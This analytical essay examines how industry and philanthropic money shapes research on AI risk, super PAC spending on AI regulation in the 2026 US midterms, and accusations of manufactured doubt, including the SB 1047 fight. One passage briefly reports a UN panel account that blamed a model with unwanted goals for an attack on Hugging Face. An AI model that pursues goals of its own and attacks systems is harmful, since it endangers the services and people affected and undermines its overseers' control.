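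Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection, and they simulated it with a community of 20 researchers. The researchers reason correctly from their data, and funding never changes their beliefs, but they use different methods, some of which make a drug look better than it is. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods favor its product by more than a set amount. Those researchers then produce more of the evidence that everyone sees and train more newcomers, who learn their methods. The more the company spent, the less often the community settled on the better treatment. When all the researchers used the same method, the company had nobody to select, and its money had no such effect.

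When a public agency gave grants to the most productive researchers, it made matters worse, because the company's money had already made its favoured researchers more productive. The agency improved the outcome only when it ignored work the company had paid for.

In AI, funders could select for opposite conclusions. A company that fears regulation might support academics who already think catastrophe is far-fetched. A developer that wants to appear responsible, or is sincerely worried, might hire safety researchers, and would probably prefer those who think technical work on its models can solve the problem. A philanthropist who fears extinction might fund people who share that fear. Researchers in all these groups, like Morganroth, could truthfully say that they held their views before anybody paid them. That would answer the charge that they sold their opinions, but money could still have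 affected which opinions became prominent.

Selection does harm in the simulation because the company favours methods that overrate an inferior treatment. A funder who favoured sounder methods could use selection to help a community reach the truth. For the heart drugs, a large trial eventually showed which method was better. No such test exists for methods of estimating the chance of extinction, so nobody can yet tell whether a funder in this field favours good or bad judgement.

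### Sound research on a different cause

For years Coca-Cola funded and publicised research on exercise and obesity. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, accept that inactivity contributes to obesity, but object that accurate research on exercise can shift blame away from sugary drinks. The tobacco industry did the same when it publicised the work of Wilhelm Hueper, who correctly found that asbestos causes lung cancer.

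They give a numerical example of how this can affect someone who reasons perfectly. The person begins by thinking it 60 per cent likely that heavy consumption of sugary drinks leads to obesity, and 40 per cent likely that inactivity does. News that obesity has risen makes both explanations more likely, with the sugary-drink explanation rising to 77 per cent. If the person then learns for certain that inactivity leads to obesity, the sugary-drink explanation falls to 63 per cent because inactivity now accounts for part of the rise, an effect statisticians call "explaining away".

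Each step of this reasoning is correct, and learning about a real cause is normally good. O'Connor and Freeborn reply that the company gives the public too much evidence about one cause and leaves it with too little about the other. The company also picks a cause the public had been neglecting, so that the news has the largest effect. Their argument therefore depends on what else the public hears. If somebody publicised the research on sugar equally well, research on exercise would complete the public's understanding of the causes.

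This is the closest formal version of the complaint that talk of future AI risk crowds out attention to present harm, but it doesn't quite fit. Inactivity and sugary drinks are rival explanations of one problem, whereas a future AI takeover and a biased hiring system are separate problems, and learning about a possible takeover gives nobody a reason to doubt that the hiring system is biased. The two problems do compete for attention, money and legislators' time, but the calculation leaves that out. Supporting the complaint therefore requires evidence that attention to one reduces action on the other, and Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of that in American legislation.

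Explaining away applies more directly when people dispute the cause of a single event. Tucker and colleagues made this kind of objection to the UN panel's account of the attack on Hugging Face, which they thought blamed the model for a failure of corporate oversight. Sound research on how AI systems adopt unwanted goals can still make readers less inclined to blame a company's weak security. Conversely, reports about poor security could make the model's behaviour seem less worrying than it was.

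O'Connor and Freeborn describe two related techniques. Opponents of a policy can stress its side effects, as supporters of fossil fuels do when they publicise research on wind turbines and birds. An industry can also promote a remedy that doesn't work, such as cigarette filters, or one whose benefits are still uncertain, such as carbon capture. An AI company could likewise publicise studies of what a safety law would cost, or suggest that future research will make powerful systems controllable. The studies might be accurate and the hope reasonable, so readers couldn't tell from their content alone why the company was promoting them.

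### Who pays for AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) applied the comparison with tobacco to AI research in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, named after Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. They looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52 per cent) had at some point received money directly from one of 14 large technology companies. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58 per cent).

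The higher share among ethicists than among other computer scientists may reflect the companies' interest in AI rather than an effort to court ethicists in particular, since the share was also 58 per cent among all the professors working on AI (48 of 83). Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't determine the funding of 118 of the 267 professors, so the true share for the whole group could be anywhere from 29 to 73 per cent. The professors also came from four elite universities, which may not be typical.

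Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that technology companies intend to influence academics, since the tobacco industry's intentions became known only through litigation. They argue that industry money can distort research anyway, through repeated contact and the need for grants. They admit choosing the tobacco comparison partly for the disgust it provokes, because computer scientists had been slow to see a problem. That may have drawn attention to the paper, but readers' disgust is not evidence about technology companies.

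*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) is a newer and much larger count, covering nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers acknowledging industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, the last year covered. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The industry figures are low estimates, because company employees who write papers don't always acknowledge a grant, and the sample leaves out NeurIPS.

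About 12 per cent of the industry-funded papers became highly cited, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers with no funding. Industry may fund better work, or its money may buy the computing power that gets work noticed. Either way, Holman and Bruner's warning about independent grants applies, because a public agency that rewarded citations would tend to support researchers whom companies had already helped.

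Strauss and colleagues come closest to measuring how much safety research takes place inside frontier developers. They collected 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies and six American universities. The companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) produced 383 of them, about a third. The sample omits other universities, non-profit groups and most of the world, so this is not the companies' share of the whole field. The papers also include work on ordinary errors unrelated to catastrophe. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities.

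Company and university papers differ less in their subjects than in their citations. Strauss and colleagues criticise the companies for concentrating on testing and adjusting models before release and neglecting the harms of products already in use. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with areas such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. University researchers probably study these areas so little partly because they lack access to company data.

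Philanthropic money supports much of the research on catastrophic risk. The main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has helped fund work at the centre of the dispute, including research by AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration. Unlike the tobacco companies' grants, its grants don't meet the third feature, because a foundation is not a company that safety laws would hurt. But industrial selection doesn't require a commercial motive, since any funder can have the same effect by paying for more research by people whose views it prefers.

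The 2023 collaboration is some evidence against suppression, because the institute published the sceptics' low estimates alongside the worried group's high ones. It is weaker evidence about selection, which happens earlier, when a funder decides which questions and people to support. Detecting selection would require comparing the views of grant recipients with those of equally qualified people who were rejected or never applied.

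### What evidence of bias looks like

Medical researchers have compared what funded and independent scientists conclude about the same products. The Canadian Association of University Teachers describes a meta-analysis by Joel Lexchin and colleagues that found a systematic bias in the published results of company-sponsored drug research. It also describes an earlier study in which researchers with ties to drug makers were less critical of the drugs under test than those without such ties. This was true even when the ties were to a rival manufacturer. Loyalty to one sponsor can't explain that, but a general sympathy for drug treatment could, whether it developed before or after the funding.

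The AI counts measure conflicts of interest, but none compares how funded and unfunded researchers rate catastrophic risk.

Research on social media offers a closer parallel, partly because some of the companies are the same. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) found that 49 per cent of 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through employment, collaboration or funding. A reader could identify such a link from only 20 per cent of the papers. A comparison with journal editors' CVs showed that public records revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If disclosure in AI is similar, counts based on acknowledgements miss many industry ties.

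Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compared topics. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how platforms themselves shape behaviour. Companies may have wanted to direct attention from their products to their users. The pattern could also arise if companies supported researchers who already studied users, or if researchers needed a platform's help for some kinds of experiment and not for others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't definitively show that the money redirected the research. Cailin O'Connor co-wrote both that study and the papers on selective sharing and distraction, so the theory and this test of it are not wholly independent.

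A similar study of AI could compare how developers and independent testers rate the same model, since both can run the same test and a third group can repeat it. Researchers could also compare forecasts of extinction risk from people with different funders, but a difference wouldn't show which group's funding had biased its forecasts.

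## Political spending on both sides of AI regulation

Companies and investors that regulation would hurt can also influence policy without funding research, by helping to elect the people who write the rules. This is the political half of the pattern's third feature. In the United States, they usually do this through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates, so they buy their own advertisements for or against them. Two networks of super PACs with opposing views on AI regulation each spent tens of millions of dollars on the November 2026 midterm elections, and both got much of their money from the AI industry.

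### Should one national law replace the states' laws?

Leading the Future began in August 2025. Its main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in AI companies, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Public First, led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, started a few months later to counter it. Public First's largest known donor is Anthropic.

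The networks disagree most sharply about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that would override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Public First wants stronger safeguards. The companies behind the networks are similarly split. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI thinks only the federal government should regulate AI, while Anthropic supports the stricter laws passed by states such as New York and California.

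Preemption matters because the states have acted first. In July 2026 members of Congress were still developing the first national AI legislation, according to CNBC (2026). New York already had the RAISE Act, which requires major developers to be open about their safety procedures and to report safety incidents promptly. If Congress replaced such laws with a weaker national one, developers would have fewer duties than before. But a strict national law could override state laws too, so people who want a single national law do not necessarily want a weak one. Leading the Future's leaders say that a national framework would protect users and create American jobs.

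### Whose money it is

Each network has one committee for each party. Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Public First has Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. A network can therefore praise candidates in incompatible terms. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that recommended a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

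Super PACs must name their donors, but the nonprofits attached to both networks do not have to. This hides more about Public First's funding, because its nonprofit, Public First Action, is the parent organisation. By early July, Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's project tracking political money, listed only $9.2 million in reported donations to Public First's three super PACs. Public First Action had by then announced raising more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News reported in September that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, and most of the other donors are unknown.

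Anthropic required that its gift not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition limits what the company's money can buy directly, but the gift can still pay for the nonprofit's other work and free more of the other donors' money for campaigning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

Leading the Future's largest donors are public, but the people it pays are harder to trace. It sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules.

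### Why the totals differ

Much of the confusion about how much Leading the Future has spent comes from the way super PACs report their accounts to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). In its first FEC filing, covering the period to the end of 2025, the lead committee reported $50.3 million received, $11.0 million spent and $39.3 million left. But the network as a whole still held $49.6 million of the $50.8 million it had raised, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), so it had spent only about $1.2 million. Most of the rest of the lead committee's spending was transfers to the network's own party committees, and adding up the spending of all three committees counts that money twice.

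Announced totals are a different problem because they can include promises. In spring 2026 the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. At the end of March the lead committee's filings showed $75.5 million, nearly all of it from four people. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and $12.5 million each from the Brockmans.

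Part of the difference is $25 million that the Brockmans did not give. Leading the Future had said they would donate $50 million, half in 2025 and half in early 2026. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in an internal message that the couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He added that he felt terrible about the distraction the group had caused. The New York Times reported the message on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the reversal to employees, who had criticised the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. OpenAI said that no outside political group speaks for the company.

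Some accounts still credit the Brockmans with $50 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler give that figure in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* for the Brockmans' donations to all causes. That total probably includes the $25 million that Greg Brockman gave to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*.

After the election, NDTV Profit put Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's, by that group's own count, at over $63 million. Leading the Future's network spent less than its total on direct campaigning in federal races, which a later, undated version of the Citation Needed page puts at $37.3 million. Figures from two separate reports add up to about the same amount. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives $27.4 million for the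 primaries, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives about $10 million for the general election. The rest of the $54 million probably went on costs that a count of federal races leaves out, such as staff and state contests. For example, the network spent more than $2 million on the election for governor of Florida.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Source |
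|---|---|---|---|
| Money announced | over $140 million | over $80 million | Axios |
| Donations reported by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $9.2 million (to early July) | Citation Needed |
| Election spending | at least $54 million | over $63 million | NDTV Profit |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 | NDTV Profit |

### The contest over Alex Bores

The networks mostly avoided opposing each other, but they did so in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a former data scientist who sits in the state Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act. Think Big spent about $8 million opposing him, partly on advertisements about his donors, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost in June.

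Published figures for spending in his favour range from about $11 million to $19 million, mainly because the counts ended on different dates and included different groups.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* | $10.8 million | $8.1 million | One committee on each side, to the day before the vote |
| Sledge | about $13 million | about $8 million | FEC records for the two networks, which give $21.3 million in all |
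| NDTV Profit | $15 million | $8 million | The two networks |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | All super PACs in favour of stricter rules, and Leading the Future |

The split of the $21.3 million is an estimate, made by subtracting the $8.1 million that other sources report was spent against Bores. The largest total, from Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, includes groups outside Public First. One of these groups, Dream NYC, had spent more than $1.7 million before the vote. Its two biggest donors were safety specialists, one at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI.

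By every count of the spending, the better-funded side lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so nobody can tell how many votes the attacks on Bores changed. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, who had written a law it disliked, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. He told the companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

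The spending may have mattered more to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are partly a signal. A legislator who promotes regulation without consulting the industry can expect an attack from one network and support from the other. If the signal works, its main effect is that some bills are never introduced, which election results don't show. There is also some evidence that the spending provoked resistance. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $20 million in ten days, and its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against the attacks on candidates who favour regulation. Bores said the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

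### What a win rate measures

In November 85 per cent of Leading the Future's candidates won, against 59 per cent of Public First's, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided when the count was made. The two groups had chosen different kinds of race, so these figures don't show that spending in favour of light regulation worked better. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, whose candidates would probably have won without it. By late October only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge.

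Leading the Future did badly where it took risks. Its largest competitive bet was Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Reports of the cost vary here too. The usual figure, $4.8 million, combines over $2 million from American Mission with $2.5 million from a new committee called Building the Future, which Transformer counts as part of the network. On 1 December the tracker had no donors for the new committee because its latest financial figures ended in September, so voters had no account of who had paid for those advertisements.

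The year's national mood also affected win rates far more than any single group did. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which covers filings to 13 November, found that 44 per cent of outside spending in decided general-election races had supported the winner, compared with 54 per cent in primaries. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 races with two candidates, or 69 per cent. But the results for individual groups were mostly close to either zero or 100 per cent. SLF PAC, which supports Republicans for the Senate, spent 3 per cent of its $345 million on the winning side, while WinSenate, which supports Democrats, spent all of its $281 million there. Democrats won most of the close races, which explains this gap better than any difference in how well the two groups spent their money.

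A high win rate can also reflect donors' choice of candidates rather than their influence on elections, because donors who want access to legislators have good reason to support people who are going to win anyway. The value of that support depends on how the winners later vote, and some of Leading the Future's winners already disagree with it. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat in the advertisement and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI. Byron Donalds, whom it helped in Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation. Public First's ten winners include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of important AI laws in California and Colorado. Two legislators who know the subject may do more for Public First's cause than many supported candidates with no record on AI.

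The advertisements seldom mentioned AI. Leading the Future planned from the start to talk about whatever would move voters, such as the economy and immigration, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Advertisements that praise a candidate for standing up to drug companies, or for loyalty to Trump, can help a donor with a stake in AI to weaken regulation. But unlike the cigarette companies' publicity, they do not create doubt about whether the donor's product is dangerous, because they make no claim about it.

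The election results are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI. Two thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, yet dozens of candidates with industry support won.

### Meta and the smaller groups

Meta announced plans for its own political committees, which concentrate on elections in the states, whose rules Leading the Future wants to override. It set aside $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a committee in California. *The AI Industry's Bid* reports that by late June those two were dormant, and Meta's only spending was $1.9 million from committees in Texas and Illinois. That is about 3 per cent of the $65 million announced. The announcement may still have had an effect, since a state legislator who knows that Meta has $20 million ready for California races can react before Meta spends it.

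On the other side, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter rules, launched in June to oppose groups like Leading the Future. OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for it. The super PAC spent over $1 million against each of two candidates, Jimmy Gomez in California and Aaron Flint in Montana, and both lost. Safety-minded philanthropies, which pay for much of the research on catastrophic risk, play a smaller part because American charities may not take part in election campaigns. Individual donors may, and advocacy nonprofits such as Public First Action may within limits.

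### Where the money is still lopsided

In the disputes over tobacco and climate, industry money overwhelmingly supported one side, and the main opponents were health campaigners, environmentalists and public agencies. Environmental groups can now spend heavily too. LCV Victory Fund, the super PAC of the League of Conservation Voters, spent $44.5 million on decided general-election races in 2026, by PaidForPolitics' count. But that money represents opponents of the oil industry, whereas in AI the money on both sides comes largely from within the industry, with a frontier developer on one side and the president of its closest rival on the other.

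The sums are already large by the standards of earlier campaigns to spread doubt. Think Big spent more than nine times as much opposing Bores in a single primary as ExxonMobil gave the Marshall Institute between 1998 and 2014. The comparison is rough, because think tank grants and attack advertisements serve different purposes, and ExxonMobil had many other ways to influence politicians. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) likens the AI industry to oil and drug companies, which have spent heavily on elections and lobbying for decades. It counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors for super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it measures the industry's overall political spending rather than its spending against regulation.

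Lobbying totals have the same limitation. Federal law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raised, but not which side they took or how much they spent on each subject. A company's total can cover taxes, copyright and government contracts as well as AI safety, and two companies can lobby for opposite versions of a bill without their reports showing that they disagree.

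Even so, the two totals, $54 million and $63 million, probably wouldn't be roughly equal if all lobbying were counted. Anthropic is the only frontier developer known to be a major funder of the network for stricter rules. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, have their own committees that donate to candidates of both parties, and Meta has committees in the states. These companies don't agree on everything, and some may support particular safety rules. But most of the companies with a large stake in AI have not spent comparable amounts to support stricter regulation.

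The industry's donors also spend on politics for reasons other than AI. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to all causes, mainly to support Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, spent more than $445 million on the election, several times the combined budgets of the two AI networks. Nobody can assign that money to one side of the AI debate, though it may make politicians more willing to listen to the donors' views on AI.

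Congress's rules favour whoever wants to stop a law. A federal AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, along with a House majority and the president's signature. This makes it hard to pass either strict national rules or a law overriding state rules. While Congress does nothing, New York and California keep their laws, the outcome Leading the Future was set up to prevent.

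## The charge that doubt about AI risk is manufactured

Super PAC advertisements seldom mention AI, so they do little to persuade anyone that it is safe. People who accuse the industry of manufacturing doubt are usually referring to what investors, executives and academics tell lawmakers and the press. They claim both that doubt about catastrophic AI risk serves to delay regulation and that the people spreading this doubt know it is unfounded. The two claims need different evidence.

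### What Baum expected in 2018

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, asked in 2018 whether companies might one day use doubt about superintelligence as cigarette companies had used doubt about cancer. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the subject better, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public to achieve something else, such as avoiding regulation. Because the two differ in purpose, the same statement can be either, and one speaker can have both motives. Politicised scepticism is broader than manufactured doubt, since it includes doubts a professor voices to protect a research budget. It can also be correct, and Baum left open that superintelligence might be impossible or harmless, and that regulating it might backfire.

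In 2018 Baum found only hints that doubt about AI risk was being manufactured. Some academics had a reason to play down talk of superintelligence, because they remembered that grand predictions had ended in funding cuts, as in Britain after a critical government-commissioned report in 1973. Steven Pinker resembled the eminent outsiders of earlier disputes, though Baum knew of no evidence about his motives. Eric Schmidt of Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had both made light of the danger while running companies that regulation could hurt. But nobody was paying for a campaign, and much of the argument took place in journals. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni apologised after publishing a quotation that compared the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump. In a second paper that year, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum reserved the word "disinformation" for falsehoods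 intended to deceive, and again found only hints of it from AI companies.

He nevertheless thought that politicised scepticism could work unusually well for AI, and gave four reasons.

1. The people who understand the technology best are also building it. Baum compared this to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.
2. Many AI researchers were already sceptical without any industry money. This made them persuasive, and other people could use their honest doubts dishonestly.
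3. The uncertainty is hard to remove. Climate projections rest on fairly simple physics, whereas there is no comparably simple theory of intelligence, and nobody can safely test a machine whose mere existence might be catastrophic.
4. Some of the companies building AI also run search engines and social networks, so they can influence opinion in ways that the tobacco companies never could.

Baum was right that researchers would struggle to reach a consensus, as the surveys show. His point about the builders applies to both sides. Yann LeCun dismissed the danger while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, but Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk about it freely. Researchers have not become more sceptical, since the share who put the risk at 10 per cent or more rose slightly between 2023 and 2024. There is no public evidence that Google or Meta has adjusted search results or news feeds to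 encourage doubt.

Baum also expected campaigns to begin when regulation threatened profits. One began in 2024, when California considered a law, though investors led it more than the large developers did. Baum suggested that companies might instead voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. OpenAI's conduct is consistent with this, since its chief executive signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023 and the company opposed the Californian bill a year later. But someone can sincerely fear extinction and still dislike a particular bill. Anthropic fits the suggestion less well, because a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would not pay for a campaign in favour of stricter laws.

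### Can someone deny a risk that nobody has established?

The later accusations are more confident than Baum's. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) adapted the usual definition of climate denial to define "AI risk denial" as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus. He compared AI companies and researchers to the tobacco industry, and to oil companies that rejected climate concerns "despite knowing better".

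Yampolskiy's definition requires a consensus, and his evidence for one is weak. He describes broad agreement within the AI safety community and beyond, citing open letters, which record only the people who agreed to sign. He also mentions a 2009 panel of the field's main American association that was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of large-scale loss of control. Later he writes that voting doesn't settle scientific questions, that safety researchers may be a small minority, and that majorities have been wrong before, as on continental drift. That is a fair defence of an unpopular view, but climate contrarians use it too, and it is inconsistent to accuse opponents of defying a consensus and then argue that consensus doesn't matter. Yampolskiy also partly withdraws the label. He thinks "skepticism" is the reasonable word for doubts about superintelligent systems, which don't yet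 exist, and keeps "denial" for people who reject the risks of existing AI.

Two years later, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, defined denialists differently, as people who dismiss the dangers and hold that AI's benefits far outweigh them. But someone can know every relevant fact, deny none of them, and still judge the benefits larger. The two authors write that their survey will implicitly reveal critics' motivations, but then say they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. The second statement fits their evidence better, because that evidence consists of arguments and the flaws they see in them.

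Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told the Guardian in May 2024 that research had linked smoking to cancer by 1955 but industry distraction had delayed regulation until 1980, and that the same was now happening with AI. His dates are loose, because the major studies appeared in 1950 and Congress required warning labels in 1965, but the delay was real. He was accusing companies of shifting the conversation from extinction to smaller problems, not of denying a finding. Other critics accuse the same companies of using talk of extinction to draw attention away from the harm their products already do.

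Naomi Oreskes also discussed the history of manufactured doubt with a technology audience, in a podcast interview for the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful product design. In its summary, the Center presents AI as a reason to learn to distinguish between "genuine scientific uncertainty and manufactured doubt". The summary does not settle which of the two a given sceptic is expressing.

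The simplest reply to this charge is that the word "denial" presupposes an established fact. The lawyer Richard Stevens makes this point in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* and argues that the label lets people dismiss critics without answering them. He was responding to an essay about people who deny AI's progress, not its dangers, but the same reasoning applies to both. His publisher, the Discovery Institute, is best known for promoting intelligent design, which biologists overwhelmingly reject, so it has its own reasons to dislike the word. His argument is still sound, because nobody has established that AI will probably cause a catastrophe.

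Some narrower claims about AI are established, and people get them wrong. Baum gave the example of Pinker, who said that, as far as he knew, there were no projects to build artificial general intelligence. A survey had counted 45, including one at Pinker's university.

### The fight over SB 1047

The campaign that comes closest to fitting the accusation was over California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The state Senate passed it in May by 32 to 1. Fortune (2024) described the fight that followed as one between AI safety experts and some of the leading venture capitalists, and Wiener said he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division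 is".

The two most prominent opponents were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds early-stage startups. Andreessen Horowitz launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Y Combinator organised a letter in which dozens of startup founders claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

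Early versions of the bill did require developers to certify their safety work under penalty of perjury. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that a perjury conviction in California requires wilfully stating something one knows to be false. An honest failure to foresee misuse would not qualify. Wiener protested in an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that August, accepting that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct. It still objected that executives would have to swear to vague matters, such as the size of the harm a model might cause, and that lawyers would advise them to list every imaginable risk. That is a reasonable complaint about drafting, but much weaker than the claim the founders had signed. Legislators later removed the perjury clause.

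The dispute over startups was more even. Wiener said that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz answered that it also covered fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) at any cost. The firm was right about the text at that point, and the legislature then added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. But the firm exaggerated how soon small companies would feel the effect. The bill covered fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the firm wrote that three existing models already exceeded this threshold. Those models, which included Meta's Llama 3.1, had used that much computing power for their whole original training, and few startups would use as much to adjust somebody else's model.

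*Lies and deception*, an article Lovely co-wrote, lists further false claims by the firm. The firm had said that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for hazardous purposes. The bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it distinguished from full or practical certainty. The firm had also claimed that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, models that anyone can download and modify. Wiener replied that the bill had never required developers to keep control over copies that were no longer in their possession. He also had the bill amended to make this clear, which suggests that an honest reader could have misunderstood the original wording.

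Lovely makes an error in the other direction. He faults Andreessen Horowitz for warning of civil and criminal liability without adding that this applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government. That was true only of criminal liability. The bill also allowed the state to seek civil penalties for breaking its safety rules, whether or not anyone had lied. The penalty for a first violation was up to 10 per cent of the cost of a model's computing power.

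Members of Congress also opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to it in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), and he answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that some of her claims were factually inaccurate. She and several colleagues then told the governor that the bill would make companies follow federal testing guidance that didn't yet exist. The bill's supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it contained no such requirement and that the government had published guidance in July. The representatives had no AI company to protect, although some of them represented Silicon Valley. False statements about bills are common in politics and don't by themselves point to a campaign by people who know the statements are false.

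Both sides also accused experts of hiding a stake in the outcome. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known as the "godmother of AI", published an article in Fortune against the bill without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company, which was valued at $1 billion. Opponents pointed to Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and had helped to write the bill. He had co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI systems and might have gained customers from compulsory audits. He gave up his shares that July. Both had a conflict of interest, but neither case shows that money changed anyone's opinion. Li was a critic of extinction warnings and might well have opposed the bill anyway, and Hendrycks had organised the 2023 statement on extinction before the bill existed.

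Opposition to the bill also extended beyond investors. Pirate Wires (2024), a publication hostile to the bill, reported that people from Silicon Valley, academia and Washington came out against it within one week in August. Lovely names two critics, Timothy Lee and Dean Ball, who he thinks objected in good faith.

The dispute over SB 1047 therefore matches only part of the pattern. Investors with money at stake appealed to lawmakers and the public to stop the bill, and some of their claims were false. But they mostly disputed what the bill would do, not whether AI was dangerous. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, made a legal argument that doesn't depend on doubting the risk. It told Wiener that the bill's benefits were close to nil because federal law already prohibits biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

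### When a demand for evidence becomes a delay

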